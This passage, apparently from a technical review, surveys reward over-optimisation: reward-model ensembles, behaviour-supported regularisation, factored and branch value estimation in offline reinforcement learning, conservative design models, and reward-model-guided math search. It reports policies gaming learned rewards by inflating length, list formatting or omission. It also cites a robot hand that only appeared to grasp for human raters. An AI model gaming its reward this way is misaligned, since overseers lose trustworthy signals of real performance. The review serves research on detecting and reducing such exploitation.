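Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. In best-of-$N$ selection, the chosen summaries beat the initial policy's 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Reinforcement learning still lowered the judge's score in some runs, most often with single models and least often with the more diverse ensembles.

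Every member of the ensemble shared some errors. Policies trained for helpfulness learned to answer in lists, which rose to about 50% of answers with the ensemble, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became short and left out numbers. If all members make the same error, the variance between their scores can't reveal it, and taking the lowest score can't remove it.

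Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can move a policy into those regions. Coste and colleagues' more optimistic results came from labels produced by one model, with random noise. The contrast gives some reason to doubt that an ensemble's success against a gold model will carry over to human data.

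### Staying with tokens that the data support

Another remedy is to estimate which text the reward model has learned about and steer the policy away from the rest. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this one token at a time, using a method called behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) that has three main steps.

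Dai and colleagues first train a reward model that also predicts the next token in the answers from its own training data. Developers usually remove a language model's next-token layer when they turn it into a reward model, but Dai and colleagues keep it and add a scoring layer beside it. The combined loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small multiple of the usual next-token loss. The prediction, $\pi_D(a \mid s)$, estimates how likely the behaviour policy was to write token $a$ after text $s$. Using this estimate avoids the chi-squared method's assumption that the reference policy wrote the data.

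Second, Dai and colleagues count a token as supported if its estimated probability exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ of one in 10,000. To check that this distinction matters, they collected answers from ordinary PPO training and compared each with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the PPO answer contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when it contained any unsupported ones. Two other runs gave similar results. Answers with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on.

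Third, they change the *Bellman operator*, the rule that computes new value estimates from old ones:

$$\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \pi_D(a \mid s) > \epsilon,\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Supported tokens get the ordinary update, but unsupported tokens get the lowest value the reward could produce, regardless of how the reward model would score the finished answer.

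The low value also affects earlier tokens. Bootstrapping usually spreads overestimates backwards, but here it spreads the low value. Suppose that after some opening the policy picks an unsupported token 40% of the time, with $Q_{\min} = -15$, and otherwise continues with supported text worth 4. Without discounting, the opening is worth $0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 15 = -3.6$. As the policy learns to avoid the unsupported token, the value of the opening returns to 4.

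Dai and colleagues prove that idealised updates of this kind improve the policy until it is the best, according to the reward model, of those that use only supported tokens. The proof doesn't cover the reward model's errors on supported text, and an agreement rate of about 76% leaves room for many of them. A long answer can also be a new combination of individually supported tokens. In the two-drug example, the method would work if the next-token estimate were accurate, because "drug B" never follows "drug A" in the recorded prescriptions. But a network that generalised from the separate prescriptions might still give "drug B" a probability above the threshold after "drug A".

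In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model relabelled 30,000 comparisons, and proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters were then trained on them. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an open instruction-following model. With BSPO, the gold reward rose throughout training for all three proxies and finished higher than with any alternative. Most of the alternatives over-optimised, including ensembles of four proxies. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to decline. This supports the view that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of the risk of over-optimisation, since it does not reliably indicate whether text is well supported by the data.

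BSPO kept its advantage when Dai and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels and when they used a smaller dataset. Thresholds between one in 10,000 and one in a million worked well, but BSPO improved more slowly at one in 1,000 and one in 10 million. BSPO also beat RPO, the pessimistic version of DPO, in about 70% of comparisons.

In a separate test without a gold reward model, GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with the initial model's at two points in training. BSPO's win rate rose from 57.5% at step 79 to 61.5% at step 158. Over the same period, PPO's win rate fell from 50.8% to 46.8%, and the win rate of an ensemble scored by its lowest member fell from 53.2% to 51.8%.

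Dai and colleagues point out that the method assumes a well-trained reward model and familiar prompts. For an unfamiliar prompt, there may be no supported answer.

### What a gold model leaves out about people

These experiments treat the gold model's labels as correct, so they measure only how badly a proxy copies them. Gao and colleagues note that their design excludes a second source of over-optimisation, the gap between the labels and what people want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A proxy that copied the human raters' judgements perfectly would still reward this behaviour.

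People are also less consistent than a model. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, and they flip labels to imitate the amount of disagreement but not its pattern. Random mistakes average out as the dataset grows, but if most raters favour long or confident answers, the proxy learns that bias more accurately from more data. A gold model also gives every answer a single score, so its unflipped labels can't form the cycles that real preferences may contain.

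The gold model is itself a reward model with limited training data, and its scores for heavily optimised text are extrapolations too. If it shares errors with the proxy, its scores will not reflect some of the damage. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this. They measured less over-optimisation with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies than with a general language model not trained on those data. Gold scores may therefore peak after the point where people would notice a decline, and measuring the difference requires studies with human raters.

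## Experiments on actions and designs made of many parts

In a simulated maze or robot, experimenters can carry out the learner's chosen action and record the true reward, so they don't need a gold model. Researchers have used such simulators to study actions with up to 38 sub-actions. Related experiments optimise designs, such as proteins and robot bodies, against a model fitted to a fixed dataset.

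### Value functions that add up sub-actions

With thousands or millions of combinations, no realistic dataset has enough examples of each one to estimate its value separately. The usual shortcut gives every sub-action its own term. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, use the sum

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d(s,a_d),$$

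where $a_d$ is the option for sub-action $d$. Each term can depend on everything about the state but on only one sub-action. For ten drugs that a doctor can give or withhold, the sum has 11 free numbers per state instead of 1,024. The best combination is also easy to find, because the learner can pick the best option for each drug separately.

Tang and colleagues prove that the sum is exact if each sub-action affects a separate aspect of the state, the rewards are additive, and the policy chooses the sub-actions independently. None of these conditions is necessary, but the only necessary condition they found is impossible to check without knowing exactly how the environment works.

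They also calculate the error for two yes-or-no choices when the learner knows the exact value of all four combinations. Their formula applies to the two-drug example, where the drugs interact badly.

| Prescription | True reward | Sum fitted without the combination | Sum fitted to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Drug A | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Drug B | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Both | −5 | 6 | −2.25 |

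With perfect data on all four options, the optimiser switches from prescribing both drugs to prescribing neither, which is also wrong. The extra data can't remove the error, because no sum of two terms matches the true rewards.

An inexact sum can still lead to the right choice. In this example, the sum fitted to all four options picks the best treatment whenever the drugs strengthen each other or their bad interaction subtracts no more than 3 points. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend the method when doctors know that the treatments work through different mechanisms, and advise against it when an interaction reverses the separate effects.

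In their experiments on a simulator of sepsis patients with three yes-or-no treatments, adding up a value for each treatment gave better policies than learning separate values for all eight combinations when the dataset had fewer than 5,000 episodes. With more data, separate values did better, because the sum's bias doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. When the behaviour policy never chose the best combination, separate values did relatively poorly even with large datasets. Adding up values worked better there because that combination's value could be inferred from its parts, though the same kind of inference fails in the two-drug example.

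Tang and colleagues also trained policies on the records of 19,287 intensive-care patients. They estimated the value of the factored policy at 91.6, with a standard error of 2.1, and the value of the clinicians' policy at 90.3, on a scale where 100 means that every patient survives for 48 hours. The difference is smaller than the standard error, and the estimates come from reweighting old records, without testing the factored policy on patients.

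### Whether the sum reduces overestimation

Beeson, Ireland and Montana argue in *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024) that using a separate value term for each sub-action can reduce overestimation when sub-actions are nearly independent. They average these terms instead of adding them. Errors are largest for actions missing from the dataset, and a dataset that lacks most combinations may still contain most of the individual options. For example, records of one patient who received all ten drugs and another who received none cover only 2 of the 1,024 possible prescriptions, but all 20 options (giving or withholding each drug). But we can't tell from these two records which drug made the difference, so value estimates can still be badly wrong even for options in the dataset.

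Separate terms reduce overestimation less when coverage plays no part. For the body with 38 joints and 30 settings per joint, adding up separate terms gave the selected combination an error about 12.6 times the typical error. If each of the $10^{56}$ combinations had its own independent normal error, the largest error would be about 16 times the typical error. Most of the benefit must therefore come from better coverage of individual options.

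Experiments by Beeson and colleagues confirm that splitting the value estimate into separate terms isn't enough without an offline correction. In a maze where the learner switches up to 15 motors on or off, the uncorrected factored method did no better than random movement. With a correction, it reached expert or near-expert performance in most cases if the data included some expert behaviour. One successful correction, conservative Q-learning, raises the estimated values of recorded actions and lowers those of other actions. In the 15-motor maze, the factored version of this method trained in 4 minutes, compared with 34 minutes for a version with a separate value for each of the 32,768 combinations. The factored version also performed better on very small datasets.

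These corrections work on one sub-action at a time, so they can't exclude an unfamiliar combination of familiar options. In the two-drug example, both "give A" and "give B" are common in the data, so a correction of this kind would leave the dangerous combination available. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) avoids this problem for ventilator settings by combining a summed value function with a restriction to the 1,870 combinations that occur in its dataset.

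When parts of an action interact, a value function that sums a term for each part can diverge over several steps. In *BraVE*, Landers, Killian and colleagues (2024) trace this to the states that follow each action. The term for "up" reflects the state reached by moving up alone, and the term for "left" reflects the state reached by moving left alone. Moving up and left together leads to a third state, which neither term describes, and repeated updates amplify the resulting error.

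For example, suppose a robot with two motors is trying to reach a goal worth 10. Running either motor alone moves it one step closer, running neither ends the attempt with no reward, and the dataset never contains both running together. With a discount factor of 0.95, each motor is worth 9.5 when the goal is one step away, so adding their values gives a prediction of 19 for running both. The next update uses 19 as the value of that position. Two steps away, each motor therefore appears to be worth 18.05, and both together 36.1. Ten steps away, the prediction for both is about 6,100, although running one motor at a time is worth about 6.

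### Branch Value Estimation

Branch Value Estimation (BraVE) uses a network that takes the state and a complete action as input and scores them together, so it can represent interactions between sub-actions. It uses a tree to find a high-scoring action without scoring every one.

Each node in BraVE's search tree represents a complete action, so the search can stop at any node and use its action. The root gives every sub-action a default setting, such as "off", and lower nodes fix more of the sub-actions while the rest keep their defaults. BraVE prunes the tree to combinations that occur in the dataset, which leaves 8,927 of about 4.2 million in the largest benchmark problem. It allows the same combinations in every state, even those that the dataset records in only one state.

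At each node, the network estimates the value of that node's own action. It also gives each branch a *branch value*, an estimate of the best value anywhere below. The search follows the branch with the highest branch value and stops when no branch value is higher than the estimate for the node's own action.

Landers and colleagues illustrate this with three on/off sub-actions. The root, [0,0,0], has a value of 8, and its branches have values of 11, 4 and −1. Because 11 is greater than 8, the search takes the branch with value 11, which switches on the first sub-action. It later reaches [1,1,0], which has a value of 16. The only remaining branch has a value of 1, so the search stops and returns [1,1,0].

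A single descent takes little computation, since 22 on/off sub-actions require at most 23 evaluations. However, the search relies on the branch values, which are also estimates. In the example, the first branch value was 11, although the branch contained an action worth 16. If the estimate had been below 8, the search would have stopped at the root and missed that action.

#### How BraVE learns its values

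For each recorded step, BraVE searches the tree for the best action $\hat{\mathbf{a}}'$ in the next state and compares it with the action $\mathbf{a}'$ recorded there. The training target for the current action is

$$Y = \lambda\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s',\hat{\mathbf{a}}')\big) - \|\hat{\mathbf{a}}' - \mathbf{a}'\|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the estimated return relative to the distance penalty. Suppose that the search finds [1,1,0] with a value of 16, the recorded action was [1,0,0], and the immediate reward is zero. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the target is $15.2 - 1 = 14.2$. If the search had found the recorded action with the same value, the target would have been 15.2. The penalty grows with the number of on/off choices that differ, whether or not those differences matter.

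BraVE then trains the branch values by passing the target up the tree to the root. At the parent of the recorded action, it moves the relevant branch value towards 14.2. To get the target for the next level up, it uses 14.2 in place of the old estimate and takes the largest of the parent's own value and its branch values. If the largest is another branch's value of 17, the target becomes 17. BraVE gives more weight to errors near the root because they can misdirect more searches.

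The trained policy chooses actions by beam search, which keeps several of the best nodes at each level and then picks the best action among them. Landers and colleagues tried widths from 5 to 500 and found little or no improvement beyond 10. Such a wide search may be safe here partly because pruning limits it to recorded combinations, whereas a search over reasoning steps can generate new ones.

### Results on the navigation benchmark

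The benchmark is a grid with between 2 and 11 dimensions and five positions along each. Each dimension has two sub-actions, one for each direction, that turn movement on or off, so the number of combinations ranges from 16 to about 4.2 million. At each step the agent loses points equal to its distance from the goal, and it gains 10 points when it arrives. In the recorded data, the action is the best one 10% of the time and a random valid one otherwise.

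Landers and colleagues compared BraVE with a factored method and with *implicit Q-learning*. Implicit Q-learning avoids estimating the values of actions that aren't in the data, but its policy needs a separate output for every combination of sub-actions. The factored method adds up sub-action values and limits each sub-action to plausible options. The table gives average returns in grids without hazards. The last column is the return from the shortest route, $10 - 6\sqrt{D}$ in $D$ dimensions.

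| Combinations | BraVE | Factored | Implicit Q-learning | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| 256 | −2.0 | −2.3 | −9.8 | −2.0 |
| 65,536 | −8.2 | −24.4 | −27.0 | −7.0 |
| About 1 million | −9.6 | −21.4 | −53.7 | −9.0 |

With up to a million combinations, BraVE stays close to the best possible return. With 4.2 million, its average return is −18.6, compared with a best possible −9.9 and an average of −66.9 for implicit Q-learning. In these grids, moves along different dimensions don't interfere with one another, but distance isn't a sum over dimensions, so the factored method is still biased.

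The next experiment added pits to the interior of the eight-dimensional grid, away from its edges. Any single move from the starting corner is safe, but moving forward in all eight dimensions at once takes the agent into the interior, so individually good choices can combine badly, as with the two drugs.

| Share of interior positions with pits | BraVE | Factored | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
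| 5% | −19.0 | −78.4 | −85.8 |
| 25% | −42.9 | −178.6 | −82.8 |
| 50% | −54.8 | −902.6 | −106.4 |
| 100% | −41.6 | −1,131.4 | −112.4 |

The factored method's score probably collapsed because the agent got stuck in the starting corner, perhaps by switching on opposite moves that cancel each other. That corner is 11.314 units from the goal, so an agent that stayed there for 100 steps would score −1,131.4, exactly the figure in the last row. A fall into a pit deducts only 113 points and ends the episode. Getting stuck is a real failure, but the benchmark's scoring makes it look about ten times worse than falling into a pit.

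Even a few hazards can cause this failure. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 positions with five pits, BraVE averaged −7.5 and the factored method averaged −531.5. In a grid of 15,625 positions, also with five pits, BraVE averaged −12.4 and the factored method averaged −18.9.

These comparisons don't show why BraVE does better. It scores whole combinations and searches only recorded ones, while the factored method does neither. In the two-drug example, restricting the search would be enough to prevent the harmful choice. None of the four sets of ablations (tests that remove or vary one part of a method) removes this restriction, so they can't separate its effect from that of scoring whole combinations.

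### Why restricting the actions was not enough

In one ablation, Landers and colleagues tested whether restricting choices to actions in the dataset is enough without the tree. They trained a plain Q-network under this restriction, using the same target with the same penalty for departing from recorded behaviour, but no tree search or branch values. It failed to learn an effective policy.

Behaviour regularisation can restrict a learner to recorded actions. This stops it from choosing combinations that nobody tried, but doesn't make its value estimates for the recorded combinations accurate. An action may be common in the dataset but very rare in the state where the learner is considering it, so the learner can overestimate its value there and choose it.

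Landers and colleagues suggest that the plain network modelled poorly how sub-actions depend on each other. In the largest problem, it had to estimate values for all 8,927 recorded actions at once. BraVE's network takes the action as input, so training on one combination can improve its estimates for similar ones.

However, the ablation changes several things at once, so it doesn't prove that the tree is responsible. A useful test would give the network the action as input and score all 8,927 combinations directly. If that worked as well as BraVE, the main advantage would come from sharing information between actions, and the tree would only save computation. All the ablations also used grids with just five pits.

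The other ablations suggest that direct training on observed outcomes matters. When Landers and colleagues removed the loss on the recorded action's own value and kept only the branch loss, some policies failed badly, especially in eight dimensions.

### Learning plausible combinations first

SPIN (Structured Policy Initialization) comes from the 2026 paper by Landers and colleagues on simulated bodies with up to 38 joints. It learns which sub-actions go together before it learns which actions earn reward. The first stage, which requires no rewards, hides some of the sub-actions in a recorded action and trains a network to fill them in from the state and the remaining sub-actions, much as language models such as BERT learn to fill in missing words.

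SPIN then freezes the network and trains a small policy on top of it. In the main experiments, this policy is trained with implicit Q-learning, which makes recorded actions more probable if they led to good results and never has to search for a maximum over all combinations. The main competing method, SAINT, uses the same type of network but learns the structure of actions and the control policy together.

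The gains depend heavily on the quality of the data. These are average returns over four simulated bodies:

| Source of the data | Factored | SAINT | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 341.8 | 343.0 | 345.2 |
| Expert policy | 778.1 | 773.1 | 778.7 |
| Partly trained and expert | 724.7 | 733.3 | 753.2 |
| Random, partly trained and expert | 388.3 | 438.9 | 499.2 |

SPIN gains almost nothing when the data come from a single policy, but with the most varied data it beats SAINT by 14% and the factored policy by 29%. This is plausibly because data from several policies contain several ways of coordinating the joints. Suppose two joints both move left in half the records and both move right in the other half. A policy that copies each joint's movement separately will move them in opposite directions half the time.

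SPIN doesn't remove this problem completely, because its policy still draws each sub-action separately once it has processed the state. It can coordinate the joints by always picking the same combination in a given state, but if it alternates between "both left" and "both right", it will sometimes move one joint left and the other right.

The largest experiment used a simulated dog with 38 joints. With 3 settings per joint, SPIN averaged 647 and SAINT 635. With 30 settings, which give about $10^{56}$ combinations, SPIN averaged 704, SAINT 563 and the factored policy 485. Across the four bodies and four types of data, SPIN took 223 minutes in total, including the first stage, to reach 95% of the factored policy's final return, while SAINT took 845.

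Landers and colleagues also tested whether the first stage learns coordination. They trained a simple classifier on the frozen network's output to predict the dog's recorded actions. It predicted 90% of individual joint settings correctly, and all 38 together in 4.52% of cases. If errors at different joints were independent, 90% accuracy per joint would make all 38 correct in only 1.83% of cases. The researchers interpret the difference as evidence of coordination.

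That inference is weak, because an untrained network shows an even larger excess. Its accuracy was 76.6% per joint and 0.10% for all 38 together, about 25 times the 0.004% expected if the joints were independent. The excess may arise because some states are easy for every joint at once. The policies' performance is better evidence, since they performed poorly on an untrained network and improved most during the first 20 passes of pretraining.

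The SPIN paper criticises BraVE for scaling poorly with the number of actions, but doesn't include it in the experiments. The concern is reasonable, since the BraVE paper, which all four SPIN authors also co-wrote, warns that the method may become inefficient when each sub-action has very many options. But it also notes that joints in simulated bodies can largely be learned separately, which makes those bodies a weaker test of harmful interactions than a grid full of pits. BraVE's largest test had 4.2 million combinations, and SPIN's largest test had no pits. Neither paper shows which method is better on the same problem.

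### From learned values to learned rewards

In all of these experiments, the dataset records true rewards and the learner estimates values. The results therefore apply only by analogy to learned reward models, which have to estimate the reward itself.

Part of the analogy is strong, because an additive reward model makes the same mistake about an untried combination as an additive value function. But only the value function amplifies the mistake through repeated updates. BraVE's pruning also has no practical equivalent for text, since a language model restricted to recorded outputs could only repeat replies from the dataset.

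Design problems are much closer to RLHF. In *offline model-based optimisation*, a learner receives a fixed set of designs with measured scores, fits a model to them, and searches for a design with a high predicted score. Choosing a design doesn't lead to later states, and the search optimises the learned score directly. The main difference from RLHF is that the data contain measurements instead of comparisons.

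*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of such problems. In one, the dataset has 1,093 molecules, each written as a sequence of 31 symbols with 591 options per position, which allows about $10^{86}$ sequences. Others involve superconducting materials, DNA sequences, robot bodies and the 5,126 weights of a robot's controller.

Trabucco and colleagues point out that a search that moves far from the data finds designs the model overrates, while one that stays very close misses the best designs, which usually lie at the edge of the data or beyond. The search can still improve on the recorded designs when the score has separable parts. If one recorded aircraft has the best wing and another has the best engine, a model that learns their separate contributions can recommend combining them. That recommendation is good only if the wing and engine work well together, and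 the equivalent assumption fails for the two drugs.

### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, make the fitted model itself pessimistic. Training repeats two steps:

1. Start from recorded designs and change each one in 50 small steps that raise the model's predicted score.
2. Lower the predictions for the resulting designs and raise those for recorded designs, while still fitting the measured scores.

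With $f$ as the model, $y$ as the measured score, $\mathcal{D}$ as the data and $\mu$ as the distribution of designs from the first step, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f(x)]\Big).$$

To see its effect, suppose that the model can set each design's score separately, and hold $\mu$ fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

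$$f(x) = \bar{y}(x) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\mathcal{D}(x)} - 1\right),$$

where $\bar{y}(x)$ is the average measured score of design $x$. If a design makes up 1% of the data but 20% of the search's results, its score falls by $19\alpha$. The penalty contains the same kind of ratio as a coverage coefficient. Averaged over the designs that the search finds, it equals $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence from the data.

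For a design that never occurs in the data, this formula gives no finite value. A real network shares parameters between designs, which limits how far the score can fall. Training also adjusts $\alpha$ so that the average prediction for designs found by the search exceeds the average for recorded designs by no more than a fixed amount. The final search starts from the best recorded design and takes the same number of steps as in training, to stay in the region where training has limited overestimation.

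Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the model doesn't overestimate the average score of the designs that such searches reach. The proof uses a simplified account of neural network training and assumes that the true score changes smoothly with the design. Because the result concerns an average, the model can still overestimate the score of the design that the final search selects.

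### What happened to the optimised designs

The experiments covered seven problems. The table compares the best recorded design with the results of two simple searches. Plain ascent uses one ordinary model's predictions, while the cautious ensemble uses the lowest prediction from several models. For each search, the table reports the true score of the best of 128 proposed designs, averaged over eight runs.

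| Problem | Source of the true score | Best in data | Plain ascent | Cautious ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | Learned model | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DNA binding | Measurements | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| DNA for protein production | Learned model | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Superconductor | Learned model | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.506 |
| Ant robot's body | Simulation | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 |
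| D'Kitty robot's body | Simulation | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| Hopper robot's controller | Simulation | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.391 |

Plain ascent made the ant robot designs clearly worse. The starting designs scored up to 0.565, but the best of its 128 proposals scored only 0.293. On the other robot body, it also finished slightly below the best recorded design. The cautious ensemble recovered much of the loss on the ant but still scored below the best recorded design. This fits the evidence from language models that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but do not always prevent it.

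Conservative models were the only method to beat the best recorded design on all seven problems. Their normalised average was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for an ensemble that uses the mean prediction and 0.750 for plain ascent. Their true scores also declined less as the number of search steps increased.

The advantage of conservative models over plain gradient ascent came mainly from the problems with continuous designs. On the three sequence problems, which most resemble text, conservative models scored 0.864, 0.945 and 0.699, about the same as plain ascent. Good coverage may explain the DNA binding result, since the dataset contains about half of the 65,536 possible sequences. Almost every candidate therefore closely resembles a sequence in the data, which is not true of long texts.

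The source of the true scores may also matter. Plain ascent appeared to succeed on all three problems where another learned model supplied them, and both of its failures occurred in simulations. Trabucco and colleagues trained these scoring models on more data than the optimiser receives, but acknowledge that the models may not always be accurate. The superconductor model ranked held-out materials well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but this tested it on ordinary materials rather than ones that a search had pushed to extremes. Seven problems are too few to establish a pattern, but a scoring model that shares the optimiser's errors would hide over-optimisation, just as a gold reward model can.

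Scoring only the best of 128 designs is also lenient, because one good design can earn a high score even if the other 127 are bad. This suits a laboratory that can build and test 128 candidates. But a language model normally gives its user a single reply, so the score of a typical design would better indicate the damage that users might experience.

Restricting the search with a separate model of the data had mixed results. CbAS, a method that learns to generate designs like the recorded ones and gradually shifts towards those with higher predicted scores, reached 0.876 on the ant robot. On the hopper, whose controller has 5,126 weights, it scored 0.141, while the best recorded controller scored 1. Staying near the data requires an accurate model of the data, which is hard to learn from only 3,200 examples when each design has thousands of parts.

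More recent methods use diffusion models to generate designs, and *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) treats the problem as one of ranking. A search for the highest score depends only on the order of the predictions, so ranking one terrible design above all the good ones would ruin the search even if every other prediction were exact.

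## Experiments on search through reasoning steps

A language model can write several possible next steps for a mathematical solution, and a process reward model can score each of them before the solution goes any further. *Step-level beam search* combines the two by repeating these actions until the solutions are complete:

1. The language model extends the partial solutions kept so far, producing $K$ candidates in total.
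2. The process reward model scores each candidate.
3. The search keeps the $b$ candidates with the highest scores and prunes the rest.

With $b = 8$ and $K = 64$, the search generates eight continuations of each kept partial solution, or *prefix*, and discards 56 of the 64 candidates at each step. A beam search over ten-step solutions uses the reward model to select candidates ten times, and a good prefix must survive each selection, whereas best-of-N uses it only once, to choose among finished solutions.

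BraVE's beam search covers only recorded actions. Here the language model generates new candidates at every step, so the search can reach text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The candidates also extend prefixes that the reward model has already scored highly, so an early overestimate affects all the candidates scored later.

### Early gains that reverse

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. Beam search was clearly better when the budget allowed only a few solutions per problem. As the budget grew to 256 solutions, its lead shrank and it often did worse than best-of-N. Some searches added repetitive, uninformative steps to the end of a solution, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. Lookahead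 search, which continues each candidate for a few more steps before scoring it, generally did even worse with the same budget.

Snell and colleagues first trained a reward model on human labels of GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-N easily exploited it. They suspect that PaLM 2's solutions were too different from GPT-4's. They replaced the reward model with one trained on PaLM 2's own solutions, which estimates how often PaLM 2 reaches the right answer from a given step. This made search useful but did not prevent the later decline.

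Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal with two other models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They used the MATH dataset and GSM8K, which is a set of grade-school word problems. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, which writes the same number of complete solutions independently. For each method they measured the *solve rate*, the share of problems for which at least one of the final solutions is correct. (They call this coverage, but it is unrelated to a dataset's coverage of a policy.)

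On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution, but it was behind by the time each produced 16. With 32 solutions, it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. Search trailed even though it used more computation, generating eight candidates for every prefix it kept.

Yu and colleagues also tested an *outcome-trained value model*, which learns from the correctness of final answers to estimate a prefix's chance of success. The table gives the percentage-point difference in solve rate between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath. For the last two rows, the training data excluded all problems at the level tested.

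| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

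The losses at 32 solutions are much larger on hard problems than on easy ones. Unfamiliarity adds 6 to 9 points to the value model's losses but only 1 to 2 points to the process reward model's, which are already very large without it.

Search can lower the solve rate even when each solution is more likely to be correct. Suppose that each independent sample has a 10% chance of being correct. At least one of 32 samples will then be correct 97% of the time. Suppose also that a search ends with 32 solutions that all descend from one prefix, and that they are all correct on 40% of problems and all wrong on the rest. Its solve rate is only 40%, but a solution picked at random is four times as likely to be correct as an independent sample. The solve rate is the right measure when a program can check every answer, as in formal theorem proving, but it exaggerates the damage from search when a user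 receives only one answer.

Another experiment gives better evidence of over-optimisation. Yu and colleagues kept the number of final solutions at eight and increased only the number of candidates at each step, which makes each selection stricter. The solve rate did not improve and in some cases fell, although the extra candidates should have helped if the scores were accurate.

The two studies' results on difficulty seem to conflict. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, larger budgets made beam search worse on the easier problems, while on moderately hard ones it consistently beat best-of-N. But they measured the accuracy of a single final answer, and they graded difficulty by how often PaLM 2 solved each problem. On an easy problem, most samples are already correct, so a search that favours misleading features can turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The other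 study's solve rate doesn't show this harm, because one correct solution among 32 is enough. By that measure, search instead does worse on hard problems, where independent attempts are most valuable.

### Which stage fails

A search can fail because the language model never writes a good next step, or because the reward model prunes all the good ones. To separate these causes, Yu and colleagues completed each prefix 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted the prefix as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. Pruning accounted for between 77% and 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and dataset. They measured this only for search guided by the outcome-trained value model, so the share for process reward models could differ.

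Selections failed most often when few candidates were valid. That is partly unavoidable, but the scores made it worse. Yu and colleagues tried choosing which prefixes to keep at random, favouring those with higher scores. At their highest setting, a prefix that scores 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one that scores 0, so the choice is nearly random. Yet this setting kept a valid prefix more often than taking the top eight, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 points on the unfamiliar problems.

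The scores may still contain information. If 8 of 64 candidates are valid, a random choice of eight includes at least one valid candidate 68% of the time, largely because the choices cover different approaches. The eight highest-scoring candidates may all be versions of the same mistake. The test also measured single selections, not the accuracy of a complete search that used random draws throughout.

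*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured final accuracy on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the process reward model its developers released for it.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by score at the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
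| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 |
| Keep 1 prefix, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Keep 1 prefix, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Keep 4 prefixes, 6 candidates each | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly picks a promising prefix, writes a complete solution from it, and credits the final score to every step in that solution. Neither this method nor the four-prefix beam search differed significantly from best-of-8, though both used much more compute. For 79.8% of problems, at least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct, so the reward model often failed to select a correct solution even when scoring complete solutions.

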